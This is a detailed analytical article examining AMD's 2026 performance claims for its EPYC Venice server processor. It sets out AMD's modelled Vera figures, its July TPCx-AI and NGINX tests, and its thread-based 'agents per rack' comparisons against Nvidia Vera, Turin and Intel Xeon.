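Turin's large cores-and-threads design may suit web serving better than compression. But for AMD's database row to be right, the ratio between the two cores would have to rise from 0.86 on SPECrate to 1.57 on MySQL. A simpler explanation is that Vera improved on Grace by more than 63 percent in server software. The only row in which AMD scored Vera above 740 × 1.63 is also the row that agrees best with Phoronix.

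Nvidia's first published SPEC scores point in the same direction. On the newer SPEC CPU 2026 suite, ServeTheHome gives 925 for a two-processor Vera system and more than 1,200 for servers with AMD's dense Turin chips. The Turin servers therefore score about 1.3 times as high per server, while AMD's June table implies 1.9 times on the 2017 suite.

### How much the leads depend on 1.63

If Vera is actually f times as fast as Grace, the corrected lead is AMD's claimed lead multiplied by 1.63/f. The faster Vera is, the smaller every lead becomes. The table applies this correction to the rack-level averages across the six workloads.

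| Vera's true gain over Grace | What it would represent | Xeon 6980P | Turin | Venice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.22 | only the extra cores | 1.95 | 3.17 | 4.41 |
| 1.63 | AMD's assumption | 1.46 | 2.37 | 3.30 |
| 2.00 | Nvidia's claim of doubled performance | 1.19 | 1.93 | 2.69 |
| 2.27 | 1.63 plus a further 39 percent | 1.05 | 1.70 | 2.37 |

The 39 percent in the last row is the largest speed gain Nvidia says software tuning can give Vera, as reported by Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia claims Vera CPU can gain up to 39% performance boost*. Applying that maximum to all six workloads favors Vera, and AMD's chips also gain from tuning, so the row is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

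AMD apparently already gave Vera a gain of about 1.97 in the SPECrate row. Correcting only the other five rows to a gain of 2.00 would raise Venice's average from 2.69 to 2.78.

Venice would still lead after any plausible correction to this number. Vera would have to be 5.4 times as fast as Grace to match Venice, and 3.9 times as fast to match Turin. The Xeon's lead is less secure, because Vera would match it at 2.4 times Grace's speed. These thresholds assume no change to AMD's other inputs, including its projection for Venice.

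An error in a single workload changes the average much less than an error in the multiplier. If Vera's gain on the database test were twice what AMD assumed, that row would fall from 4.05 to about 2.03, but the average of all six would fall only from 3.30 to 2.94. The multiplier applies to every server row, so an error in it shifts them all in the same direction and does not cancel out.

### AMD's reasons

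AMD had few alternatives because it could not buy a Vera and Nvidia had not yet published SPEC results for the chip. Phoronix had run some of the first public tests, and AMD used the average of all of them instead of picking those on which Vera gained least over Grace. Nvidia had approved the workloads, so it could not easily object that they were unfair to its chip.

AMD's June post states that the Vera figures are modelled, and the methodology document gives the factor, links to the review and notes that the gains are "subject to workload characteristics". These disclosures allowed Overclock3D's *AMD claims huge CPU advantage over Nvidia’s “Vera” chips* to report that AMD had never tested a Vera and that the estimate involved a lot of guesswork.

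AMD could have made a better estimate from the same review. Phoronix published results for individual tests as well as the average, so AMD could have scaled its Java row by Vera's gain in Java and its SPECrate row by the gains in compilation and compression. It could also have published a range. AMD's own formula gives Venice roughly 2.7 times Vera's performance if Vera's gain is the doubling Nvidia claims, and roughly 3.3 times if it is the 1.63 Phoronix measured.

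## Venice against the previous generation: the 1.7x projection and the July tests

In June AMD projected that a node with two 256-core Venice chips would have about 1.7 times the performance of a node with two EPYC 9965s. In July AMD published tests of the two chips, and the largest gain in its main set of five tests was also 1.7 times. The match means little because the June figure is a projection for ordinary server software, while the July figure is one measured result on an AI benchmark.

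### A target from 2025

AMD had been using the figure for a year by then. In June 2025, insideHPC's *AMD Announces New GPUs, Development Platform, Rack Scale Architecture* (2025) reported that AMD expected Venice to offer up to 256 cores and up to 1.7 times the performance. At its Financial Analyst Day that November, AMD promised more than 1.7 times the "performance & efficiency" and more than 1.3 times the thread density on a slide, according to Mujtaba's *AMD Zen 6 “EPYC Venice” CPUs Offer Over 70% Performance & Efficiency*. The 1.7 figure changed from a maximum to a minimum within five months, and neither wording ties it to a benchmark.

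On July 10, 2026, Club386's *AMD confirms Zen 6 launch for July 2026* still described the 70 percent as a gain in general CPU performance. On July 14, TechSpot's *AMD's Zen 6 Epyc chip packs 256 cores* (2026) had "up to 1.7x faster AI" in its headline. The article's text contains neither the figure nor a benchmark, and AMD did not publish its AI test results until July 23, so TechSpot may have applied the older, general target to AI.

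### The factors behind the June table

AMD's "about 1.7" covers three different per-node multipliers. Each is Venice's rack figure in the June table divided by Turin's, multiplied by the ratio of their node power (1.41/1.18, or about 1.195). This gives 1.79 for SPECrate 2017 Integer (2.40/1.60 × 1.195), 1.53 for server-side Java, and 1.66 each for NGINX, Redis, Memcached and the database test.

AMD attributes its estimate to SPECrate and internal testing but does not give the scores behind it. AMD's product brochure lists scores of 4,900 for Venice and 3,240 for Turin, a ratio of only 1.51, which seems to contradict the 1.79 figure.

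In the endnotes to the July keynote slides, AMD (2026) divides the same 4,900 by a Turin score of 2,740, which gives 1.79, so the whole gap comes from the choice of baseline. The lower score also explains Turin's rack figure of 1.60 in the June SPECrate row, which does not follow from the published scores. Dividing 2,740 by AMD's 1,459 for Vera and multiplying by 0.85 for the number of nodes gives 1.60.

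AMD does not explain why it used 2,740, but the settings it lists suggest a possible reason. Both the Venice estimate and this Turin score use "performance determinism", a mode that holds all chips of one model to the same speed. The alternative, power determinism, lets each chip use its full power allowance, so better chips run faster. Server makers trying to set a record would normally choose whichever settings score highest, and they also had more than a year and a half after Turin's release to tune their systems.

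That makes 1.79 defensible as a comparison in one mode, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the hardware. AMD's Venice estimate assumes version 6.0 of its compiler and fast MRDIMM memory, while the Turin score comes from version 5.0 and ordinary modules. The faster memory is an advantage of the new platform, but the newer compiler might speed up Turin too. The 1.51 ratio understates the gain because it compares an early estimate for Venice with a mature result for Turin. A buyer who already gets 3,240 from a Turin server should still expect a ratio closer to 1.5 than to 1.8, at least at first.

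The baseline also affects Venice's advantage per watt and per dollar. Against a baseline score of 2,740, Venice delivers 1.49 times as much SPECrate throughput per rated watt and 1.44 times as much per dollar of list price. Against 3,240, those ratios fall to 1.26 and 1.22.

### How AMD set up the July tests

AMD dated the main tests July 11 and used single-processor systems, whereas the June model used two-processor nodes. The EPYC 9996 and EPYC 9965 both ran on reference boards that AMD builds for development and testing.

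| | EPYC 9996 (Venice) | EPYC 9965 (Turin) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cores / threads | 256 / 512 | 192 / 384 | 1.33 |
| Rated power | 600 W | 500 W | 1.20 |
| Memory type | DDR5-8000 | DDR5-6400 | 1.25 |
| Peak memory bandwidth, all channels filled | 1,024 GB/s | 614 GB/s | 1.67 |
| Level-3 cache | 1,024 MB | 384 MB | 2.67 |

AMD tested Venice with ordinary server memory, so the chip had well under the 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth that AMD advertises. Programs limited by memory might have gained more with MRDIMMs. Every machine ran the same operating system, and AMD ran each workload as a self-contained module, which kept network and disk bandwidth from affecting the results.

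For the July tests, AMD divided an agent's work into stages, merged them into five groups and matched the groups with benchmarks. It left out the reasoning stage, where a language model usually runs on GPUs, saying it had already demonstrated the lead of its Instinct GPUs there. Besides its own chips, AMD tested Intel's Xeon 6980P and Amazon's Arm-based Graviton5. It did not test Vera, so the results provide evidence of how much faster Venice is than Turin but none about Vera's speed.

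### What the five tests run

The 1.7x result comes from TPCx-AI, a benchmark from the Transaction Processing Performance Council, the industry body behind the TPC-C and TPC-H database tests. Its ten tasks, called use cases, imitate the machine-learning work of a large retailer. They include sorting customers into groups, forecasting sales, filtering spam, detecting fraud, transcribing phone calls and recognising faces. For each task, the software prepares the data, trains a model and applies it to new data. Most of the tasks use classical statistical methods and a few use neural networks, but none involves a large language model or an agent.

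The score of 5,983 AI use cases per minute (AIUCpm) is a composite measure of speed, not a count of models trained in a minute. The benchmark times data loading, training, and the use of the trained models both one at a time and in parallel streams. It then converts the geometric mean of these times into a rate that also rises with the size of the data set.

AMD used scale factor 30, roughly 30 GB of data, and added copies of the benchmark until they occupied all the cores. Official TPC results follow stricter rules, so AMD's scores are best compared only with each other.

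AMD uses TPCx-AI to represent the stages in which an agent gathers context, plans its next step and checks its work. It reasons that the benchmark and these stages both involve many small steps that pass data along a pipeline. AMD's description of its method includes two more tests for this group: a tokenizer, which splits text into the units a language model reads, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model. Both are closer than TPCx-AI to what an agent does when it plans. But the footnote for the group lists only TPCx-AI scores, and AMD published none for the tokenizer or Llama.

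AMD's figures for this group differ slightly from the TPCx-AI scores. AMD puts Venice at 3.45 times the Xeon's performance and Turin at 2.01 times, while the scores give 3.42 and 1.98. For the other four groups, AMD's ratios match the raw scores to two decimals. AMD may have used another run of TPCx-AI or mixed in the other tests, but Venice's lead over Turin rounds to 1.7x with either set of figures.

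AMD tested document retrieval with FAISS, a search library from Meta. AI systems often convert passages of text into lists of numbers, called vectors, so that passages with similar meanings end up close together. An agent can then find relevant documents by looking for the nearest vectors. AMD's test measures how many queries per second the system can answer when finding the ten nearest vectors among one million. The index first narrows the search to some of its 4,096 clusters, then compares compressed vectors. Each compressed vector is 64 bytes, so the million take up only about 64 MB. A large company's document collection could be thousands of times bigger and depend much more on main memory, so the result may not apply to it.

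The "enterprise tools" test covers the databases an agent might query. It runs five jobs in rotating order on 32-thread virtual machines: transactions and analytical queries on MySQL, reads and writes on Redis, and a mixed workload on MongoDB, a document database. AMD combines the five results into a geometric mean. Because the results count different things, only the ratio between two chips' scores has a clear meaning. Tom's Hardware points out that the combined score may hide performance details that the individual results would show, and the same applies to the agent test.

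That test, which AMD calls "ephemeral tools", comes closest to the work in an agent's sandbox. AMD gave tasks to a leading language model, recorded the commands and tool calls it made, and replayed them as fixed scripts. There are five kinds of session:

- software development, with tools such as git and grep
- compressing and trimming the context an agent carries along
- signing and verifying files
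- editing images
- reading documents and indexing them for search

All five run at once, each as a single-threaded process, and AMD adds processes until total throughput stops rising. Replaying fixed scripts makes the test repeatable and gives every chip the same work. It also removes the pauses in which a real agent waits for its model, so the test measures how fast a fully loaded processor gets through tool calls. The result gives little indication of how many live agents the processor could host or how long each would wait.

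In the last test, NGINX answers requests from the wrk load generator, as it did in June. AMD uses this test to represent both the gateway that receives users' requests and the service that streams answers back.

### The results

The two right-hand columns below divide each ratio by the increase in cores and in rated power.

| Test | EPYC 9996 | EPYC 9965 | Ratio | Per core | Per rated watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
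| TPCx-AI (AIUCpm) | 5,982.91 | 3,458.79 | 1.73 | 1.30 | 1.44 |
| FAISS (queries per second) | 751,453 | 472,079 | 1.59 | 1.19 | 1.33 |
| Enterprise tools (combined score) | 6,054,748 | 3,867,149 | 1.57 | 1.17 | 1.30 |
| Replayed agent sessions (combined score) | 4.451 | 2.970 | 1.50 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| NGINX (requests per second) | 28,789,170 | 24,320,476 | 1.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Geometric mean | | | 1.50 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

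On average, Venice did 50 percent more work than Turin with 33 percent more threads and a 20 percent higher power rating. Most of the gain therefore comes from the extra cores, though each core is also about 13 percent faster. That is a good result, given that each core gets less power than in Turin. The 1.5x average is still well short of the projected 1.7x, which only TPCx-AI reaches. Without TPCx-AI, the average is 1.45x, and the result on the test built from actual agent sessions is 1.50x.

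Memory and cache probably help explain why TPCx-AI gained most. AMD also tested the EPYC 9755, a 128-core Turin chip with the same memory as the 9965. Going from 128 to 192 cores raised the TPCx-AI score by only 28 percent, which suggests that a shared resource limited the cores, although the 192-core model's compact cores are also slower. Venice then scored 73 percent higher than the 9965, with a third more cores, 67 percent more memory bandwidth and twice as much cache per core. Memory and cache can't fully explain the difference, because FAISS and the replayed sessions also gained 28 percent between the two Turin chips but rose less with Venice.

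The effect of memory is clearer in an AI test that AMD ran on June 26 and reported in the keynote endnotes. Two-processor servers ran the language model GPT-OSS-20B entirely on their CPUs. The Venice server produced 1,528 tokens per second and the Turin server 824, a ratio of 1.86. AMD printed Venice's ratio to Intel, 1.37, but left its ratio to Turin blank. Intel's 128-core Xeon beat the 192-core Turin chip by 35 percent, close to its 38 percent advantage in peak memory bandwidth. The 128-core Turin chip reached 93 percent of the 192-core model's speed. Extra cores evidently add little speed in this test without more memory bandwidth.

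AMD has measured a gain larger than 1.73x in AI work. A buyer who plans to run small language models on CPUs could see more than "up to 1.7x", while one who needs a gateway for web requests could see much less.

### The figures AMD used at the launch

AMD published the 1.7x AI result in a technical post on its website, on the same day as its launch press release. In the text of that post, AMD emphasizes its average lead over Intel instead. In the press release, AMD (2026) claims the best per-core performance, the highest thread density and the most agents per watt, per dollar and per rack, but gives no speed-up over Turin. Its separate announcement of the EPYC 9006 series gives none either.

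On stage, AMD's chief executive Lisa Su gave a higher figure, saying that Venice has 1.8 times the performance of Turin, according to GamesBeat's *AMD unveils 6th Gen Epyc CPU ‘Venice’ as best server CPU*. The keynote slide labels this as an estimate on the SPEC CPU 2026 suite, but the endnotes contain no 2026 score for Turin. They do contain a comparison on the 2017 suite, with 4,900 for Venice and 2,740 for Turin. That ratio rounds to 1.8, so AMD may have put the wrong year on the slide.

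Digital Citizen's *AMD EPYC Venice Launches With Up to 256 Zen 6 Cores* lists three more gains over Turin from the launch: 1.8 times the tokens per second, 1.7 times the agents per watt and 1.4 times the performance per watt. None is a measured result for the EPYC 9996.

| AMD's figure | What it compares | How AMD obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| about 1.7x performance | two-processor nodes, Venice against Turin | projected in June |
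| 1.7x AI performance | single processors on TPCx-AI | measured in July |
| 1.7x agents per watt | threads per rated watt, with Venice at 400 W | calculated from specifications |
| 1.8x performance | two-processor servers on SPECrate | estimated, against a Turin score of 2,740 |
| 1.8x tokens per second | GPU servers, with a 96-core Venice model | projected from tests of older chips |
| 1.4x performance per watt | racks of equal power | apparently the June model, 3.30/2.37 |

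The agents-per-watt figure is easy to confuse with the TPCx-AI result, but calculating it doesn't require running a program. AMD divides 512 threads by 400 watts for Venice and 384 threads by 500 watts for Turin, which gives a ratio of 1.67. With Venice at the 600 watts of the July tests, the ratio would be 1.11.

The tokens-per-second figure is for servers in which the processor feeds a GPU. AMD tested an older EPYC chip with part of a language model's weights in the processor's memory, and found that the connection to the GPU limited the speed. Venice doubles the bandwidth of that connection, so AMD projects an upper limit of 1.8 to 1.9 times the throughput. AMD's keynote chart shows a smaller gain, with Venice at 1.6 times Turin and 1.8 times Intel's chip.

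### Checking the June projection

The July 11 NGINX result lowers Venice's web-serving figure in the June table to about 2.35, the same as Turin's. A data centre limited by power would therefore gain nothing in web serving by replacing Turin with Venice.

AMD ran NGINX again on July 20, this time using virtual machines with one copy of NGINX for every eight threads, and got a very different result.

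| Requests per second | July 11 | July 20 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 9996 (Venice) | 28,789,170 | 38,451,232 | +34% |
| EPYC 9965 (Turin) | 24,320,476 | 24,907,610 | +2% |
| Graviton5 | 15,331,108 | 15,929,450 | +4% |
| Xeon 6980P | 10,162,179 | 10,526,326 | +4% |

Results for three of the four chips barely changed, while Venice's rose by a third. Venice went from 1.18 to 1.54 times Turin's result. Virtual machines normally reduce speed slightly, so they alone are unlikely to explain the gain. More likely, something in the earlier set-up limited Venice, such as the number of NGINX copies or their placement on the cores. AMD lists the same firmware version for Venice on both dates, so a firmware fix is also unlikely. AMD used the later result in the keynote and the earlier one in its technical post, and did not comment on the difference.

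The later result deserves more weight because it agrees with the other tests AMD ran that day on the same single-processor systems. Venice led by a factor of 1.62 on both Redis and the MySQL transaction test, 1.53 on video encoding with FFmpeg and 1.29 on encryption with OpenSSL. Still, such a large change within nine days shows how much a vendor's benchmark result can depend on set-up.

The next table applies the June formula to the July 20 ratios, using AMD's June figure for any workload where AMD published no new measurement.

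| Workload | June factor | July 20 ratio | Venice rack, June | Venice rack, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPECrate 2017 Integer | 1.79 | – | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Server-side Java | 1.53 | – | 3.76 | 3.76 |
| NGINX | 1.66 | 1.54 | 3.30 | 3.06 |
| Redis | 1.66 | 1.62 | 3.10 | 3.02 |
| Memcached | 1.66 | – | 3.47 | 3.47 |
| TPROC-C | 1.66 | 1.62 | 4.05 | 3.95 |
| Geometric mean | | | 3.30 | 3.23 |

AMD's projection for Venice was slightly too high on all three workloads that AMD later measured. But these errors are small compared with the uncertainty about Vera, which alone could reduce the 3.3x figure to about 2.7x.

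This check is limited because the June factors describe servers with two processors, while the July ratios come from single ones. Two Venice chips have 1,024 threads, and software that scales well to 512 may not scale to 1,024. Outside tests of two-processor servers do include large gains, up to 93 percent in Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 6 EPYC ‘Venice’ deep dive and benchmarking*.

AMD does not give the program versions or settings behind Turin's June results, so the July tests may also differ in software and workload, even where the test name is the same. AMD ran every July test itself, on its own boards, and published the chips' rated power but not the power they drew. These figures overstate Venice's advantage per watt if Venice runs closer to its 600-watt limit under load than Turin does to its 500-watt limit, and understate it if Turin runs closer to its limit.

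## Cores, threads and "agents" per rack

AMD also compares the number of cores that fit in a rack. In its June post, it wrote that a liquid-cooled rack such as the Dell PowerEdge IR7000 holds more than 27,000 Turin cores and will hold more than 36,000 Venice cores. It gave a figure of 22,500 cores for a Vera rack. By this count, a Venice rack will have 1.6 times as many cores as a Vera rack.

The density figures and the 3.3x claim describe different racks, although AMD published them in the same post. In the 100 kW model, the power budget covers about 69 Vera nodes, or roughly 12,100 cores. AMD later estimated that a rack with 22,500 Vera cores needs about 185 kW. AMD did not give the power or number of processors for the density comparison, but 144 processors per rack would fit both of its figures, with 27,648 Turin cores or 36,864 Venice cores.

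AMD conceded that sandboxes and cores "aren't directly equivalent", but labelled the figures "cores/sandboxes per rack" anyway.

### Threads as a stand-in for agents

In July AMD began advertising agent counts, and its product page for the new chips, *World’s Best Server CPU Portfolio for the Agentic Era*, promises more agents per watt, per dollar and per rack. AMD counted threads instead of running agents, as it did for its 1.7x agents-per-watt claim over Turin. In the endnotes, AMD assumes "a consistent theoretical workload" and warns that real capacity depends on the model, memory and software. StorageReview notes that no standard benchmark for agent workloads exists.

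For Venice and Vera, dividing threads by rated watts gives:

- Venice, 256 cores at 400 W: 512 / 400 = 1.28 threads per watt
- Vera at 450 W: 176 / 450 = 0.39 threads per watt

Venice's lead is therefore 3.27 times. Its closeness to the 3.3x rack figure is a coincidence, since this calculation involves no performance data.

At the launch, AMD advertised Venice as having 2.8 times the agents per watt of a competing chip. Digital Citizen says that chip is Vera, but StorageReview reports that it is the AGI CPU, a 136-core server chip from Arm. The arithmetic supports StorageReview, because the Arm chip's 136 threads at 300 watts come to 0.45 threads per watt, and Venice's 1.28 is 2.8 times that. AMD's claim that Turin has twice Vera's agents per watt is also roughly correct, since the calculated ratio is 1.96.

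The table below uses the thread counts and power ratings in AMD's endnotes, and adds Venice at its full 600 watts and Vera at its lowest power setting.

| Processor | Threads per watt | Lead of 400 W Venice | Cores per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venice, 256 cores at 400 W | 1.28 | – | 0.64 |
| Venice, 256 cores at 600 W | 0.85 | 1.50 | 0.43 |
| Turin, 192 cores at 500 W | 0.77 | 1.67 | 0.38 |
| Vera at 250 W | 0.70 | 1.82 | 0.35 |
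| Xeon 6990E+, 288 cores at 450 W | 0.64 | 2.00 | 0.64 |
| Xeon 6980P, 128 cores at 500 W | 0.51 | 2.50 | 0.26 |
| Arm AGI CPU, 136 cores at 300 W | 0.45 | 2.82 | 0.45 |
| Vera at 450 W | 0.39 | 3.27 | 0.20 |

AMD compared a low-power version of its own chip with Vera at its highest power setting. Venice's lead is 2.2 times with both chips at their highest power ratings, and 1.8 times with Vera at 250 watts and Venice at 400. A lower power limit always improves this measure, because the chip keeps the same number of threads even if they run more slowly.

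StorageReview identifies the 400-watt chip as the EPYC 9956, but the only 256-core chip in Tom's Hardware's list of launch models for the SP7 socket is the 600-watt EPYC 9996. Tom's Hardware's *AMD splits Zen 7 into three EPYC families for 2028* (2026) adds that AMD used two different definitions of power, Default CPU Power for Venice and TDP for its competitors.

Counting threads instead of cores matters most in the comparison with Intel's 288-core chip, which runs one thread per core. That chip has the same number of cores per watt as the 400-watt Venice, so AMD's twofold lead comes entirely from counting a second thread on each Venice core.

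For agents per dollar, AMD switched to the list price of the EPYC 9996. That works out to about $29 per thread, compared with $31 for Turin and $55 for the Xeon 6980P. Venice improves on Turin by only 7 percent on this measure. AMD left out Vera because Nvidia has not published a price, and the calculation excludes memory and the rest of the server.

The per-rack claim is based on the 100 kW model and the 600-watt chip. AMD calculates that Venice fits 2.08 times as many cores as Vera into that power budget, Turin 1.86 times as many and the Xeon 6980P 1.24 times as many. The last two figures compare Turin and the Xeon with Vera, although StorageReview presents them as Venice's leads over those two chips. Venice fits 1.12 times as many cores as Turin into the same budget, and 1.68 times as many as the Xeon.

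### The July rack table

In its July infographic, AMD also promises more than 40,000 agents in a single rack. The endnote for this claim compares four racks, which AMD modelled using specifications from Nvidia and the server makers Supermicro and Gigabyte. The rows below for threads and power per processor are derived from AMD's figures.

| | Nvidia rack, Vera | Supermicro rack, Turin | Supermicro rack, Venice | Gigabyte rack, Venice |
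|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleds × processors per sled | 32 × 8 | 24 × 8 | 42 × 4 | 24 × 8 |
| Processors | 256 | 192 | 168 (AMD printed 144) | 192 |
| Cores | 22,528 | 36,864 | 43,008 | 49,152 |
| Threads | 45,056 | 73,728 | 86,016 | 98,304 |
| Rack power | 185 kW | 144 kW | 137 kW | 269 kW |
| Power per processor | 723 W | 750 W | 818 W | 1,403 W |
| Cores per watt, relative to Vera | 1.00 | 2.10 | 2.57 | 1.50 |

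The 144 in the third column is almost certainly a mistake. Forty-two sleds with four processors each hold 168 processors, and 168 × 256 gives the 43,008 cores that AMD lists. AMD may have carried 144 over from the June racks. The error is harmless if AMD calculated the rack's power for 168 processors, but if it used 144, the full rack would draw about 160 kW, and the lead in cores per watt would fall from 2.57 to 2.20.

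AMD's figure of "over 40,000 agents" fits the 43,008 cores in the Supermicro rack. AMD is counting one agent per core, although in its endnotes it uses threads to represent agents. Counting threads would have given 86,016 agents.

None of the four racks matches the 100 kW power budget behind the 3.3x figure. The launch presentation's headline was that a Venice rack has 2.2 times as many cores as a Vera rack. StorageReview points out that the racks compared differ in power, with the Gigabyte rack at 269 kW and Nvidia's at 185 kW. At equal power, the Gigabyte rack's lead shrinks to 1.5 times, less than the Turin rack's 2.1.

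The Gigabyte rack's figure of 1,403 watts per processor is hard to explain, since the Supermicro rack needs only 818. AMD's table seems to label both Venice racks "400W", while StorageReview treats the Gigabyte rack as using the 600-watt flagship. Even the larger chip would not account for that difference. AMD may have used the rack's maximum rated power instead of an estimate of what its parts draw.

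The Supermicro rack is the better argument for Venice, with 1.91 times Vera's cores at 26 percent less power. But it runs each chip at 400 watts, while the 3.3x calculation uses 600 watts. At 400 watts each core gets 1.6 watts instead of 2.3, so it will run slower under heavy load. AMD's benchmark results for the 256-core chip are for the 600-watt version, so they don't apply to this denser rack.

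AMD's power estimate for Vera may also be high. Subtracting the processors' rated power and the 15 percent allowance for losses leaves about 180 watts per Vera for memory and everything else, compared with about 150 watts per Turin. Nvidia says Vera's memory typically uses less than 30 watts, while standard DDR5 uses well over 100, so Vera should need less than Turin. The BlueField network processors in Nvidia's rack could explain the higher figure for Vera.

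### What a thread count leaves out

Thread counts don't account for how fast each thread runs. At 100 kW, Venice has 2.08 times as many cores, so each Vera core would have to do 2.08 times as much work as a Venice core for the two racks to match. Nothing in AMD's June model or the Phoronix tests suggests a gap that large, so Venice probably keeps a lead in total work, but the size of that lead depends on the speed of each core.

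Some CPU work also has a deadline. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by attempting many tasks, and CPUs run and check the code it writes. NVIDIA says some of these checks finish too late to influence the next training step, which wastes the tokens the model generated for those attempts. Adding slow cores lets more checks run at once but doesn't speed up a single long check.

Two threads on one core also share its resources. ITdaily reports AMD's figure of a 30 to 50 percent throughput gain from running two threads per core. At that rate, the 512 threads of Venice do as much work as about 333 to 384 cores running one thread each, and each thread runs at 65 to 75 percent of the speed it would have alone. Vera also has two threads per core, so this matters little when comparing the two chips if they gain about equally, but it does matter when comparing either with chips that have one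 thread per core.

The table shows how well thread counts predict throughput on agent work. It compares the ratio of threads with the ratio of throughput measured in AMD's July replay of recorded agent sessions, using the scores Tom's Hardware lists.

| Venice compared with | Ratio of cores | Ratio of threads | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 9965 (Turin, 192 cores) | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
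| EPYC 9755 (Turin, 128 cores) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.92 |
| Xeon 6980P | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Graviton5 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 1.78 |

Among AMD's own chips, thread counts match the test results fairly closely. They understate Venice's lead over the Xeon and overstate by 50 percent its lead over Graviton5, which has one thread per core. AMD did not test Vera this way, so the size of the error in its Vera comparison is unknown.

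A rack can run out of memory before it runs out of threads. An agent that is waiting for its model to respond uses almost no processor time, but its sandbox still occupies memory. NVIDIA lists up to 400 TB of memory for the Vera rack and recommends 200 TB, or about 8.9 GB per core. With 200 TB, the rack can hold 50,000 agents at 4 GB each, slightly more than its 45,056 threads, but only 12,500 at 16 GB each.

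The Supermicro Venice rack would need about 380 TB of memory, or 2.3 TB per processor, to match Nvidia's recommended memory per core. That would be expensive. Tom's Hardware reports that contract prices for memory chips roughly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and rose again in the second. AMD's agents-per-dollar figure excludes this cost because it is based on processor prices alone.

### How Nvidia and Intel count

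Nvidia counts one sandbox per core. It claims its 22,528-core rack can run more than 22,500 concurrent environments, which it says operators often map to dedicated cores. This is more cautious than AMD's approach of counting threads. Comparing the Gigabyte rack's 98,304 threads with Nvidia's 22,500 sandboxes would make Venice's lead look like 4.4 times, twice the actual ratio of cores.

Nvidia claims more than four times the capacity of x86 server racks. If capacity means cores, the x86 rack in this comparison has at most 5,632, the equivalent of 44 processors with 128 cores each. heise online's *Nvidia attacks AMD and Intel with ARM server processor Vera* points out that AMD and Intel already offered more cores per rack than Vera, and that Supermicro's servers fit 160 x86 processors in one rack. With Turin's 192-core model, that would be 30,720 cores, so Nvidia must have chosen a far less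 densely packed rack as its baseline.

Intel announced its own dense rack a week before AMD's June post. Intel (2026) lists 36,864 cores at about 100 kW, and the manufacturer Foxconn plans to build a CPU-dense rack. That core count equals 128 of Intel's 288-core chips. Futurum Group notes that Intel's total matches or slightly exceeds AMD's projection of more than 36,000 Venice cores. If AMD's June rack holds 144 of the 256-core processors, it also has 36,864 cores.

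AMD bases its claim to the most agents per rack at 100 kW only on comparisons with Vera, Turin and the 128-core Xeon, which leave out Intel's rack. AMD's model allows about 25,100 Venice cores with 50,200 threads at that power. Intel's rack has more cores but fewer threads, so either company can claim the lead by choosing what to count. The two power budgets may not include the same components, and neither count accounts for differences in core speed.

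Intel assumes the most agents per core. Futurum's *Intel’s COMPUTEX Keynote Reframes an Iconic Company as a Silicon-to-Systems AI Lab* reports Intel's claim of up to 150,000 agents per rack, or about four per core. That may be realistic for agents that spend most of their time waiting, but it makes the three companies' headline numbers impossible to compare. At Intel's rate, the Vera rack would run about 92,000 agents and the Supermicro Venice rack about 175,000.

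Intel later argued for a stricter measure. *Count the Work Done. Not Just the Cores*, an article by Eibschitz Segal on Intel's website, proposes counting the agent workflows that a rack completes within a set response time, power limit and cost. The calculation multiplies theoretical capacity by three factors, for how well the system distributes work, how much it loses to bottlenecks and queues, and how much it gains by moving routine tasks to dedicated circuits. If the first two factors are 0.8 and the third is 1, a rack with a theoretical capacity of 40,000 agents delivers 25,600.

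Eibschitz Segal cites an analysis of 739 conversations with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. CPU-side processing and waiting took less than 1 percent of the total time for a single request, but up to 15 percent with 32 requests at once, mostly because of scheduling and queueing. She concludes that a faster core cannot eliminate a queue. Faster cores do shorten queues, though, because each job finishes sooner, so the finding doesn't settle whether a buyer needs more cores or faster ones.

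She proposes that every performance claim for agents state the number of simultaneous requests, the response-time target and the losses between theoretical and delivered capacity. AMD's endnotes give none of these for its agent counts, and neither does Intel's June press release, which advertises "the highest agent density available".

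## Comparisons with Nvidia's own published Vera results

AMD had to estimate Vera's speed in June, but Nvidia published SPEC CPU 2026 scores for the chip on July 21, 2026, Quartz (2026) reported. AMD compared those scores with its own Venice runs that month. By those scores, a two-processor server with the 256-core Venice has 2.24 times the integer throughput of a two-processor Vera server, down from the 3.4 times implied by AMD's June figures.

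### Nvidia's scores

Nvidia published its Vera scores at the end of a white paper on the chip's architecture, whose text appears in GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera CPU Architecture*. Nvidia ran the 14 programs in the integer part of SPECrate 2026 on Vera and on AMD's 128-core, Turin-generation EPYC 9755.

| | Vera | EPYC 9755 (Turin) |
|---|---|---|
| Processors × cores | 2 × 88 | 2 × 128 |
| Memory | 1,536 GB LPDDR5X-9600 | 2,304 GB DDR5-6400 |
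| Copies of each program | 352 | 512 |
| Compiler | GCC 15.2 | GCC 15.2 |
| Overall score | 925 | 898 |
| Score per core | 5.26 | 3.51 |

Nvidia labels both scores as estimates. It did run the benchmark, but SPEC's rules require hardware that customers can buy, and Nvidia used a reference system for Vera.

Vera's total is 3 percent higher with 31 percent fewer cores, so each Vera core did 1.5 times as much work. Nvidia's charts show only the per-core comparison and highlight four workloads typical of agents, where the lead reaches 1.8 times. When Tom's Hardware asked about this, Nvidia replied that agents run many sandboxes at once while each step of an agent remains sequential, so what matters is how fast each core runs when the whole chip is busy. Nvidia published individual results for Vera, from 483 for the zstd file compressor to 1,670 for the ns3 network simulator, but not for the EPYC,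 so nobody outside the company can check the 1.8 figure.

Nvidia calculated these per-core figures by dividing the score of a fully loaded server by its number of cores. ServeTheHome's *Diving Deeper on NVIDIA's Vera CPU* mistakenly treats them as single-threaded results.

ServeTheHome's criticism of Nvidia's choice of the EPYC 9755 for the comparison is stronger. The 9755 is slower per core than the Turin models with an F in their name, which run at higher clock speeds, and it has lower throughput than the 192-core 9965, AMD's best Turin chip on that measure. In a separate article, ServeTheHome suggests that Nvidia chose the 9755 because its total under GCC was close to Vera's.

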